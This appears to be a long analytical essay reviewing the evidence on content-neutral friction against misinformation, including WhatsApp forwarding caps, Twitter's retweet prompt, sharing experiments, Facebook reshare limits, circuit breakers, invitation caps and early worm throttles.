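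Broadcast lists were another way around the forwarding cap. In 2019, when the cap was five, a user could send a message to as many as 256 contacts through one list. Large groups also weakened the cap, because a group could then have up to 256 members and one forward to five full groups reached about 1,280 people. Meta noted in its post on Brazil that reaching a million people would take more than 4,000 groups. However, an organised campaign can divide the forwarding among many accounts.

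A cap on each account restricts a network of accounts much less than it restricts one person with a single account, and campaigns do appear to use such networks. Poynter (2019) quoted the director of a Brazilian fact-checking site, who suspected political operators of using foreign phone chips to get past WhatsApp's spam restrictions. *From fake news to real protests*, a study of 13.4 million messages from 1,444 public political groups in Brazil, identified 1,575 accounts that posted identical content within short periods around the 2022 election.

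### What the caps slow down

Liu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether harmful messages rely more than harmless ones on long, wide forwarding chains. About 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated messages from 5,953 groups. A professional fact-checker examined all 2,019 items that carried the "forwarded many times" label in the last three months of 2023, and classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as political propaganda.

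The researchers could see when a message appeared in each group but not where it had come from. They inferred the likely paths from the timing, then estimated the shape of the full cascade, assuming they had seen about 2 percent of groups. By these estimates, harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as normal viral messages. They reached about five times as many people as normal messages overall, but many of those normal messages had never been forwarded, while the harmful ones came only from the viral items.

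| Type of message | Estimated breadth | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 |
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 |
| Normal viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 |

The differences in shape are statistically significant but small, and the method is imprecise for short chains. When Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated cascades about six steps deep, it overestimated depth by 17 to 25 percent. The caps had also been in force for years when the data were collected, so the study cannot show how the same messages would have spread without caps. The study gives some support to the idea that caps affect harmful messages more than harmless ones, but the two overlap in shape so much that caps must also slow a lot of harmless material.

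Some viral messages are useful. In Colombia, 21.6 percent of the viral messages in the study by Garimella and colleagues contained regional information such as road closures, accidents, missing people and approaching natural disasters. Another 23.3 percent were advertisements, including job openings and scholarships. In Indonesia, 31 percent were advertisements, and over half of these promoted events and opportunities such as seminars and internships. A delay of a few hours does little harm to a scholarship notice but may make a flood warning useless. No study has measured how many such messages the caps stopped or delayed.

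The balance may be different in political groups before an election. Melo and colleagues cite a fact-checking agency that reviewed the 61 most shared images in Brazilian public groups and found only 10 percent of them true. A cap that slowed those images would have slowed mostly images that had not been found true.

Supporters of the caps also argue that delay gives accurate information time to spread, a point MIT Technology Review made in 2020. Garimella and colleagues found little evidence of this. Their samples contained 158 false items in India and 53 in Indonesia, and they found only one case of a group member correcting one. They found no fact-checks among the viral messages in any of the three countries, although fact-checkers had already debunked much of the misinformation. One false story, about escaped convicts abducting children, had circulated in Latin America since 2016. Delaying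 a rumour by a few hours makes little difference if it lasts for years or nobody in the group corrects it.

### Evidence on violence

No known study isolates the effect of forwarding caps on violence, even though violence prompted the first cap. Existing studies measure forwards, estimate how far messages travel or simulate their spread, so they do not show whether the caps saved lives.

Counting killings before and after July 2018 would not show whether the cap reduced them. WhatsApp changed several things in India at about the same time, including the cap, the quick forward button and a label for forwarded messages. Attacks may also have become more or less common for reasons unrelated to the app. However, for six months India had a cap of five while other countries had a cap of 20, and Messenger's cap reached the Philippines three months after its announcement. Comparing rumours and attacks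 across these places and periods would have been difficult, but more informative than a worldwide count of forwards.

Later unrest shows that caps do not prevent all organised violence. *From fake news to real protests* links coordinated activity on WhatsApp to the attacks of January 8, 2023 in Brazil, when both the cap of five and the one-chat limit were in force. This leaves open whether the attacks would have been larger without the caps or whether the caps barely affected the organisers.

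A drop in forwards might not bring an equal drop in killings, because a mob forms in one place and a rumour can be deadly without spreading widely. The median group in the data from Uttar Pradesh had 104 members. With a cap of five, a single forward to groups of that size could still reach up to 520 people, which could be enough to alarm a village. The cap would do more against a rumour that has to travel through many groups to reach the next district.

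## Confirmation steps before people share

Confirmation steps are easier to study than WhatsApp's caps because researchers can see what people share on a public network. They can show a prompt to some people and not others, and they can check whether it slows false posts more than true ones.

An extra click is the most neutral of the prompts that platforms and researchers have tried, because it takes the same small effort for every post and gives no hint about what might be wrong with any of them. A prompt to read an article or add a comment before sharing is nearly as neutral. A reminder that false news exists is less neutral because it raises the subject of truth, even if it appears before every share. Asking users to judge a post's accuracy is the least neutral of these, although it leaves the judgment to them.

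These confirmation steps all count as content-neutral friction if the platform applies them to every post. Offering a fact-check does not, because someone must first decide which posts to check and whether they are true.

### An extra click

*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts during the 2022 US midterm campaign. The researchers recruited 3,501 American Twitter users through a paid survey platform and showed each four political tweets. The two true tweets were about applications for student debt relief and separate school bathrooms in Florida. One false tweet said that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms, and the other said that President Biden was hiring more tax investigators than the country had detectives. Participants could share one tweet on their own account, or none.

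The researchers assigned people at random to five groups. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Group | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False shares per 100 true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 28.0% | 29.7% | 94 |
| Extra click | 3.6 points lower | no change | 82 |
| Reminder about false news | 11.5 points lower | 8.1 points higher | 44 |
| Offer of a fact-check | 13.6 points lower | 7.8 points lower | 66 |
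| Request to assess the tweets | 14.1 points lower | no significant change | about 50 |

The extra click reduced sharing of false news by about an eighth and did not appear to reduce sharing of true news. If that result holds, even a content-neutral step can increase the proportion of shared news that is true.

The evidence for it is weak, though. Guriev and colleagues call the effect on true tweets a precisely estimated zero, but each of the two groups had just under 800 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly four points either way. The extra click may have had no effect on false sharing, or it may have reduced true sharing by just as much. The researchers also measured people's choices on the first screen, where the extra-click group learned that they would have to confirm later, so the 3.6 points reflect how people reacted to hearing about another step before they had taken it.

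The steps themselves also seem to reduce sharing. In the group with no prompt, 57.7 percent of participants picked a tweet on the first screen, but only 13.9 percent went on to click a button that looked like Twitter's retweet button, and 11.3 percent completed the retweet. Guriev and colleagues had added these screens to keep the false tweets from spreading. Some people probably gave up because of the clicks, while others may never have meant to post anything from a survey. *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on Facebook in which each additional click substantially reduced sharing. Because the statements in that experiment were false, it doesn't show whether clicks deter people more from sharing falsehoods than from sharing true statements.

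### Prompts to read or comment first

Twitter prompts users to open an article before retweeting it, which takes a little more effort than a click. Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, class this prompt among measures that make people pause and consider whether something is true. In December 2020 Twitter said that the prompt led to "more informed sharing", according to 9to5Mac. But people could open more articles without sharing fewer false ones. Reading an accurate article helps when its headline is misleading, but reading a false one may persuade the reader. The prompt also doesn't cover images or claims posted without a link.

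Researchers have made much more detailed studies of Twitter's prompt to add a comment. On October 20, 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, the company changed the retweet button worldwide so that it opened the form for a quote tweet, which is a retweet with the user's own comment above it. A user who left the form blank still sent an ordinary retweet. In its announcement, Twitter (2020) acknowledged that the change added friction and said it hoped this would make people consider why they were passing a tweet on.

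*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined the prompt's effect on more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15 percent on average. The prompt was meant to slow misinformation, but retweets of outlets that independent raters had classed as low in factual quality fell no more than those of other outlets, and possibly less.

Twitter's own account is consistent with this. In an update on its election measures, Twitter (2020) said the change had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing overall. Android Central's *Twitter gives up on its quote tweet experiment, restores retweet feature* reported that quote tweets rose by 26 percent, but retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20 percent. Few of the additional quote tweets were thoughtful, since 45 percent contained a single word and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters.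 Twitter brought back the ordinary retweet button on December 16.

The prompt was probably not the only cause of the drop. Many users didn't realise that they could still retweet without a comment, according to Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment*, so for them retweeting took more effort than Twitter intended. The company had also announced other changes for the same day. It stopped using likes as a reason to recommend strangers' tweets, which could also have reduced retweets because people saw fewer of those tweets. Because Twitter made these changes for everyone at once, no comparison group kept the old design.

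Determined users can also switch to another way of sharing. During the same election, Twitter disabled retweets of a Donald Trump tweet that it had labelled misleading. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter's policy against election-related misinformation in action* found that plain retweets stopped abruptly, but Trump's supporters began quoting the tweet instead. Quote tweets had been largely critical before Twitter acted but became overwhelmingly supportive afterwards.

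Twitter chose that tweet, like the others it labelled, for its content. It labelled about 300,000 tweets around the election and hid almost 500 of them behind warnings, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). Users could share the hidden tweets only if they added a comment. Of the people who saw labelled tweets, 26 percent saw them before the label appeared. The general prompt avoided that delay but also slowed the sharing of every accurate report.

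### How a neutral prompt had uneven effects

Twitter's October change applied the same rule to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but retweets fell by about 20 percent for left-leaning outlets and about 5 percent for right-leaning ones. If each side had started with 100 retweets, the left would have dropped to 80 and the right to 95, raising the right's share from 50 to 54 percent.

Ershov and Morales conclude that conservative users were less responsive to the prompt. In separate data on individual users who shared news, conservatives changed their behaviour significantly less than liberals did. The researchers rejected several other explanations, including bots, the sentiment of the tweets and the outlets' criticism of technology companies. They also found the difference in tweets by college football teams, which have little to do with politics. Teams from mainly Republican counties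 lost fewer retweets than teams from Democratic ones, so the difference probably came from the users rather than the news.

Conservatives may have responded less because they trusted Twitter less or because they cared more about spreading their side's news, but the reason is unclear. Visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, and fell more for liberal outlets. This makes it less likely that liberal users had merely switched to quote tweets that brought in as many readers.

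A prompt that people can click past mainly slows those who choose to heed it. If false news makes up a higher proportion of what the others share, the prompt will raise the overall proportion of false news even as it reduces total sharing. A forwarding cap is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on users' cooperation.

A neutral rule can also have uneven effects because groups already behave differently. Tech Policy Press describes research in *Nature* on why platforms suspend right-leaning users more often. A possible explanation is that people on the right share more low-quality news. The quote-tweet prompt, by contrast, hurt left-leaning outlets more. Neither result proves that the company intended it. But a platform that chooses friction to avoid favouring a side cannot assume that the effects will be even, and it may not know which side loses until it measures them.

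Ershov and Morales judge that Twitter's policy failed, because it did not reduce misinformation relative to factual news and it slowed one side's news more than the other's. That verdict is fair if the aim was to increase the proportion of news that was factual. If the harm depends on how many false posts people see, the general drop in sharing still did some good, though sharing of accurate news fell by a similar amount.

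### Why the two studies may disagree

In the experiment by Guriev and colleagues, a small extra step reduced the sharing of false content but did not change the sharing of true content. On Twitter, a somewhat larger step reduced the sharing of content from reliable and unreliable outlets about equally. The experiment's margin of error may explain much of the difference in results, but the studies also measured different things.

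Ershov and Morales compared outlets, while Guriev and colleagues compared individual claims. Outlets with poor records also publish true stories, so if users had become more careful about which of an outlet's stories they shared, its total retweets might not have shown the improvement.

People also behave differently in a survey than on Twitter. The participants had just answered questions about politics and news, and they were choosing among four tweets from an account the researchers had created, so someone who had doubts about one tweet could pick another. Twitter users in October 2020 were scrolling through posts from familiar accounts and saw the prompt each time they tried to retweet.

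The sample may also have affected the results. Lemoli, in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth (Guriev, Henry, Marquis, and Zhuravskaya) Comments*, notes that the participants were not representative of Twitter users, mentioning education and Democratic leanings. If liberals respond more to prompts, as Ershov and Morales found, a liberal-leaning sample will make prompts look more effective than they would be across the platform.

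### Reminders that false news exists

People in the experiment saw a reminder to "think carefully" before retweeting, with a note that a lot of false news circulates on social media. The reminder appeared once, on its own screen, and did not identify any tweet as false. Even so, it cut sharing of false tweets by 41 percent and raised sharing of true ones by 27 percent, so total sharing hardly changed.

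To explain this, Guriev and colleagues built a model of why people share political news. In the model a person wants to look well informed, to persuade others and to show loyalty to a side. These motives combine into a value for sharing a given tweet:

V = α₀ + α₁v + α₂a + α₃va

Here *v* is the probability that the person thinks the tweet is true, and *a* is how well it fits the person's politics. The constant α₀ covers everything else that makes the tweet appealing, such as surprise. The other weights were positive, so people preferred tweets they thought were true, tweets that fit their politics, and especially tweets with both qualities.

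A prompt can change sharing through three channels in this model:

- **Beliefs.** The person revises *v* or *a*, for example after reading a fact-check.
- **Salience of reputation.** The beliefs stay the same, but the person cares more about looking well informed, which changes the weights.
- **Cost.** Sharing anything takes more time or effort, which makes sharing nothing more attractive.

The researchers asked everyone to estimate how likely each tweet was to be true, and paid up to a dollar for accuracy. They estimated the weights from people's choice of tweets, and the effort of sharing from how many people shared anything at all. They then simulated each prompt with some of the channels removed. Beliefs contributed almost nothing, even to the effect of the fact-checks, while salience and effort together contributed about ten times as much as beliefs.

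Beliefs mattered little because the prompts barely changed them. Participants already had a fair idea of which tweets were true, giving the false ones an average 36 percent chance of being true and the true ones 77 percent. Many of those who shared a false tweet probably had doubts about it, so a prompt could work by leading them to give those doubts more weight. The fact-checks did lower people's estimates for the false tweets, but only slightly, perhaps because participants could choose not to read them.

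The model also explains how an extra click could affect true and false news differently. The added effort reduces sharing of both. The brief pause also makes people think a little about their reputation, which further reduces sharing of false news but increases sharing of true news. For true tweets, the two effects roughly cancel out. The reminder took about as much effort as the click but had by far the largest effect on how much people thought about their reputation.

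This explanation depends on the model, since nobody observed people thinking about their reputations. Lemoli finds it surprising that a reminder could have opposite effects on true and false tweets without a matching change in what people believed. He suggests that the reminder may have led some people to switch from a false tweet to a true one. The experiment made switching easy because everyone could share one of four tweets, two of which were true. In an ordinary feed, someone who decides against sharing a false post doesn't have to share anything in its place.

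Other experiments support the drop in false sharing better than the rise in true sharing. Guriev and colleagues cite an overview by Pennycook and Rand (2022) of twenty studies of accuracy prompts, which are similar reminders to consider whether something is true. False sharing fell in all twenty, but true sharing rose in only about half, often by an uncertain amount. *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that an accuracy reminder could modestly widen the gap between people's intentions to share true and false news, but improving their feelings about the other party had no measurable effect on those intentions.

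A larger experiment followed during the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 10,000 users of X. Its preregistered plan called for 40 tweets instead of four, half true and half false, and balanced between the parties (Guriev, 2024, *Motivations to share true and false information online*). The result therefore depends less on the choice of a few tweets. *Fighting misinformation with truth* reports that a reminder could again do better than fact-checking. The reminder worked much better when people also saw uncontroversial true news that they could reliably tell from the false. A reminder may therefore achieve little in a feed where most political news is doubtful or disputed. The plan did not include an extra-click group, so the larger experiment leaves open whether a click alone can favour true news.

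### Asking people to judge accuracy

Asking people for a judgment takes more effort from them than reminding them. In the experiment by Guriev and colleagues, one group had to assess all four tweets before they could share one. This group shared about half as many false tweets as the group with no prompt. Its sharing of true tweets did not differ significantly, although it had only 353 people. Total sharing fell, which had not happened with the reminder.

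Fazio (2020), whose results Guriev and colleagues summarise, asked people to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. Of those who gave explanations, 39 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to share one or more false headlines, compared with 57 percent of those who did not. The figures for people who said they were extremely likely to do so were 17 percent and 24 percent. Willingness to share true headlines did not fall. The study measured only stated intentions.

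Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 1,668 people in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*. Some had to mark each headline as accurate or inaccurate, and some also had to give reasons. Both requests reduced intentions to share true and false headlines, but false ones more. Writing out reasons improved the mix of true and false headlines people intended to share more than marking accuracy alone did. Adding a checklist of reasons to the written ones brought no further improvement.

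Whether such a result counts as a success depends partly on how the change is calculated. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a user who shares 20 percent of the true posts they see and 10 percent of the false ones. If a prompt lowers both rates by five points, the gap is still ten points, which would have counted as no effect in many earlier studies. But the user now shares three true posts for every false one, up from two.

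The improvement compounds when posts pass through several people. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of true and false posts and three users in a row share at these rates. The prompt raises the number of true posts that get through for every false one from eight to 27. The loss of true posts compounds too, and only 42 percent as many get through as would without the prompt. The calculation assumes that each new reader is as discerning as the last, but a false post may spread most among people who are inclined to believe it.

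### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments are poor evidence of how people respond after months of prompts. Guriev and colleagues gave each participant a single prompt, while a regular user of a social network might see thousands. The quote-tweet prompt ran for eight weeks, and Twitter still reported a 20 percent drop in sharing when it ended. That suggests the effect lasted more than a few days, but we can't tell from a single figure whether it was shrinking.

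If the model is right about why prompts work, their benefits may fade at different rates. A click takes the same effort the hundredth time, so that effort should continue to reduce sharing. Salience seems more likely to fade, since people tend to stop noticing a message they see all day. The same problem affects prompts shown to people who supervise AI agents. Because salience was what favoured true news over false, a prompt that at first improved the mix could end up only slowing all sharing.

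Showing prompts less often might help. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that a platform could ask for a judgment on only some shares and get some of the benefit with fewer of the drawbacks. Jahn and colleagues similarly proposed showing quizzes at random. Testing either idea would mean giving different users different numbers of prompts for several months and comparing what they share at the end.

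## Removing or pausing resharing on Facebook

Removing reshared posts from people's feeds is a much harsher limit than showing a prompt, which users can click past. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*. They randomly assigned consenting US users either to an ordinary feed or to one without anything that friends, groups and pages had reshared. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, which covered the presidential election and the dispute over its result. Reshares normally made up more than a quarter of the posts in people's feeds, according to the paper.

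Iyer's (2023) *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Facebook invited 14.6 million users to take part and 193,880 (1.3 percent) consented. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that 7,730 became full respondents. Participants were heavy users, with even the control group spending 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average US user, so the researchers weighted their main results to resemble the wider population.

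Political news fell from about 6.2 percent of the feed to 2.5 percent. Iyer gives these figures for untrustworthy news sources, but they fit political news much better, since untrustworthy sources supplied only about 3 percent of what users saw in an ordinary feed. The limit reduced content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third, about half the proportional drop in political news, but there is no sign that it favoured trustworthy sources.

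News knowledge also fell, by 0.07 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The drop was clear within the sample but uncertain for Facebook users in general. Affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, changed by less than 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no change in trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy or support for political violence.

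Participants without reshares spent only about 5 percent less time on Facebook than the control group, and they did not move to other platforms in significant numbers.

### What one person's feed can show

The experiment removed reshares from the feeds of a few thousand people on a network with more than 200 million US users. Their friends kept seeing and resharing posts as before, so R hardly changed. If Facebook removed reshares for everyone, a post could reach only its author's audience unless people copied it by hand. Publishers might then write different posts, and participants would hear different things from their friends. An experiment on individual feeds cannot measure these effects.

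Tom Cunningham, who analysed this experiment and two others on Facebook's feed, argues that their results are compatible with social media having a large effect on the whole country. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or slightly under 0.03 a year. An effect too small for the experiment to detect could therefore equal a year's rise in national polarization. Participants had also used the changed feed for only about six weeks, on average, when they answered the questions. Cunningham estimates that the aggregate effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than the one these experiments measure.

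That multiplier is a rough guess, and Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarization. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. A network-wide limit could have a larger or smaller effect than the experiment measured.

Harm can also occur without a change in average opinion. Suppose reshared posts drew one user in 10,000 into political violence. That would be about 20,000 people across the country but fewer than one among 7,730 respondents, and the average survey answer would not change. The same problem affects experiments that target particular content. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 percent and found no measurable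 effects on attitudes. Exposure to those sources was highly concentrated, so any harm may have been too.

The ordinary feed was also unusual at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its feed during a companion experiment that ran on the same dates. They estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in that period. Removing reshares may have achieved less than usual because Facebook had already removed some of the worst material. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) found that Facebook later made news less visible. The same limit might therefore have different effects today.

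### How a billion reshared posts spread

A limit on resharing does the most good if false posts depend on resharing more than other posts do. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, examined all the posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 1, 2020 and February 1, 2021, about 1.02 billion. They could reconstruct the cascades of the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Those posts made up 1.2 percent of the total but drew 54.5 percent of the views.

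The researchers counted a post as misinformation if Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated it false, which gave them about 114,000 misinformation cascades. Ordinary users started 89 percent of these. By contrast, most large cascades overall began with Pages, the public profiles that celebrities, companies and news outlets use. Pages had 17,956 followers on average, while users had 495 friends, so a Page could reach a large audience without a long chain of sharing.

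Compared with other cascades of the same size, false ones were deeper on average, gained fewer reshares at each step and grew more slowly. Using a separate panel of participants, González-Bailón and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation.

This pattern favours a limit on depth, since cutting off long chains would have removed a larger share of the audience for false posts than for other posts. But Facebook's own rules may have produced the pattern. At the time, a Page lost visibility after two false ratings in 90 days and a group after three, while ordinary users faced no comparable penalty. The researchers think this is the simplest explanation for why misinformation spread from person to person. Facebook extended the penalties to users in 2021, and nobody has shown whether false posts still spread the same way.

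A depth limit would also miss much of the audience for false posts by Pages. Among large misinformation cascades, 10.6 percent of those started by Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7 percent of those started by users.

Limiting the heaviest sharers could achieve less than those users' share of the traffic suggests. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026) simulated a social network and found that when a platform removed its most influential spreaders, the remaining users partly replaced them. Estimates that only subtract the removed accounts' posts from past data were therefore too optimistic.

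### The emergency measures of 2020

Between July 1 and December 1, 2020, large cascades of misinformation fell by about 90 percent, large political cascades by about 70 percent, and large cascades of all kinds by about 30 percent. Views of false posts dropped from around 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election on November 3. They jumped the day after the election and then declined again. In December, as Facebook withdrew many of its emergency measures, the number of large false cascades rose about tenfold.

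González-Bailón and colleagues think that moderation became stricter as the election approached and that the emergency measures accelerated the decline. The timing in December supports this, since interest in politics does not usually surge then. But the decline had begun in July, about three months before October 9, when they say the period of intense intervention began. They could not separate the effects of the different measures, and Meta did not provide the details that the academic researchers requested.

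Even if the emergency measures caused the whole drop, friction could not take all the credit. A leaked congressional memo describes 12 of the 63 measures, and Jackson (2024) summarises them in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Several depended on content judgment:

- Facebook reduced the reach of posts that its classifiers thought might be hate speech or incitement, and reduced it more the more confident the classifier was.
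- It reduced the reach of posts that matched keywords about voter fraud.
- It demoted publishers with low ratings for news quality, and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

Facebook also stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old, whatever its subject. Its classifiers could not reliably identify political groups in the groups' first two weeks, and many of the groups disputing the election were that new. Facebook kept this rule after the election, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that it had rolled back as many as 22 emergency measures. Nobody outside the company has measured the effect of this content-neutral rule on its own.

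### How an automatic pause works

The emergency measures included a "virality circuit breaker", an automatic pause on posts that spread unusually fast. A breaker of this kind works in four steps:

1. A counter triggers the breaker when a post passes a threshold, such as 1,000 shares in an hour.
2. The platform holds the post. It may stop recommending it or block further shares, while people who already have it can still read it.
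3. A moderator reviews the post and decides whether it breaks the rules.
4. The platform releases an acceptable post, and removes or restricts one that the moderator rejects.

The trigger and the hold can be content-neutral, because a program only has to count shares, but the review cannot. If the platform released every post after a fixed time without review, the whole procedure would be neutral, but it would then be a waiting period, which mainly delays a post unless interest in it fades.

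In 2020, Facebook tested a version that slowed viral posts so that moderators had time to check them (Engadget, *Facebook is reportedly testing a 'virality circuit breaker' to stop misinformation*). According to Fortune (2020), critics had complained that the company's fact-checkers usually responded days late.

The best argument for pausing resharing is that late removals prevent little engagement. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that the posts Facebook removed had already received more than three quarters of the engagement they would ever have received. Only 61 of the removed posts were viral and 3,782 were not, but removing a viral post prevented 7,289 engagements on average, compared with 151 for a non-viral post. Facebook also took longer to remove viral posts. A pause that reached those few posts early could have prevented much more engagement.

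However, a neutral trigger gives reviewers a lot of harmless material. If Facebook had paused every post that reached 100 US reshares in the period that González-Bailón and colleagues studied, it would have paused about 56,000 posts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 4,700 hours a day. Fact-checkers rated fewer than one in a hundred of those posts false, although they never examined most of the rest.

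A higher threshold makes review manageable but delays action. About 900 posts a day eventually reached a million views, and reviewing them would take 75 hours, but a trigger at that threshold would act only after each post had been viewed a million times. A trigger based on speed would catch some posts sooner but would be less effective against misinformation, which in this data grew more slowly than other posts of the same size.

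Reviewers also make mistakes. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared posts and engagement after Facebook's new policy with the earlier trend. Posts on anti-vaccine pages fell by 51 percent, but posts on pro-vaccine pages also fell, by 26 percent. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups rose 52 percent above the earlier trend. A pause in resharing would give reviewers more time, but they would still have to decide what to remove, and people could still look for the removed content elsewhere.

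### What a breaker did in simulation

Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated breakers on the same Twitter data that they used for prompts and removals:

| Measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Breaker on every claim, cutting virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Ban after three strikes, for verified accounts only | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% |

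In the model, a 10 percent cut in virality has a large effect because the expected number of posts grows exponentially with virality. If people are posting about a claim at 100 times its baseline rate, the cut reduces that to 63 times (100 to the power 0.9), so posts in the next five minutes fall by more than a third. The reduction then compounds because fewer posts mean less virality later. To copy the result, a platform would have to find out how much less often to recommend a post to cut virality by 10 percent.

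The modest combination applied a breaker to 5 percent of claims after two hours and removed a fifth of the posts concerned after four hours. It also had a prompt that cut sharing by 10 percent, continued bans on accounts Twitter had already removed, and a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers. Even a perfect breaker on 5 percent of claims could prevent only about 5 percent of posts on average, so the prompt and the bans must account for most of the 53.3 percent. In the aggressive version, breakers covered 10 percent of claims and acted twice as fast, the prompt cut sharing by 20 percent, and the follower threshold fell to 50,000.

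All these breakers acted on claims that analysts had already identified as misleading, so the simulation tests pauses that depend on a judgment about content. A content-neutral breaker would not need that judgment, but it would also slow true stories, which the model does not include.

### Deep reshares

Facebook's staff wanted limits that ignored content. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan for an experiment in countries at risk of violence, says these "content-agnostic levers" could fill gaps where the company lacked fact-checkers and its classifiers worked poorly. The staff also considered them easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

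They planned to test three changes for a month. One would slow posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares, and another would show people fewer posts that had passed through two or more reshares. The third would stop Facebook from using predictions of later sharing to rank posts. Each change would apply to 1 percent of users, with another 1 percent as a control group.

The plan says such measures have the highest "recall", meaning they catch the largest share of content that might lead to violence in crises like those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. A measure with high recall can also slow a lot of harmless material, which may be why the staff also intended to track "essential content". A staff member wrote that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in both countries and seen inflammatory content fall, but the document gives no figures for this and no results from the planned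 experiment.

Another internal report, described by Social Media Today, found that people were four times as likely to see misinformation in a share of a share as in a typical photo or link on Facebook. After a few more shares, they were five to ten times as likely, and in India they were twenty times as likely to see it in deep reshares. These numbers also support a limit on reshare depth, but they don't show that depth itself makes posts false. Falsehoods may travel further, or people who share falsehoods may belong to networks that share more of everything.

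Employees also proposed acting against pages that gained large audiences by resharing unoriginal material. These pages accounted for nearly two thirds of the misinformation from pages but less than a fifth of page views, according to Time. The employees argued that limiting these pages would not affect original speech or reduce how often people used Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, appeared to discourage further research when they presented the idea.

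### Caps on group invitations

Rate limits on group invitations were one way Facebook could slow a movement that depended on a few very active people. After the 2020 election, groups called Stop the Steal spread the false claim that Joe Biden had not won. An internal Facebook report, which BuzzFeed News published, found that 67 percent of people who joined these groups had received an invitation. 0.3 percent of inviters sent 30 percent of the invitations, and each had invited more than 500 people.

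Facebook had already capped invitations at 100 per person per day, after groups opposing coronavirus quarantines grew in the same way. While the Stop the Steal groups were growing, it added a limit of 30 an hour for users inviting new friends to certain new groups. These limits were "effective only to a certain extent", according to the report, and the groups still grew substantially.

The daily cap was too loose to prevent this. A user could invite 500 people in five days without exceeding it, and 6,400 between the election and the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In the largest group, 137 members had each invited at least 500 people, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups, so even under a stricter cap they could have split the invitations among themselves.

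A limit on the total number of invitations per person would have been more selective. A limit of 50 would not have affected the 82 percent of inviters who invited fewer than ten people, while the most active 0.3 percent would have lost at least nine tenths of their invitations. If people accepted those invitations at the average rate, the limit would have directly prevented about 18 percent of all joins. The remaining growth came from less active inviters and from the third of members who joined without an invitation.

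## Limits on worms, spam, trading programs and software packages

An ordinary program can't reconsider what it is doing when it hits a limit, as a person can on reaching one of Facebook's invitation caps, so the limit can only work by restricting speed or volume. Engineers have limited automated senders this way for more than twenty years, often against opponents who rewrite their programs in response.

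### A throttle for computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine with little or no human help. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard Labs proposed a limit based on how infected and healthy machines connect to others. An infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one connects more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently.

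Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version, which handles outgoing connections as follows:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines, and connections to these pass at once.
2. A connection to any other machine also passes if the list has room. If the list is full, the connection joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same address. That address replaces the oldest one on the list.
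4. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts from the machine.

The throttle never examines the worm's code, so it can stop a worm that nobody has seen before. Antivirus software relied mainly on signatures, which skilled people had to write for each new virus while it was already spreading. The last step makes the throttle a crude classifier, because it treats a long queue as a sign of infection, but this classification is based only on the number of connections.

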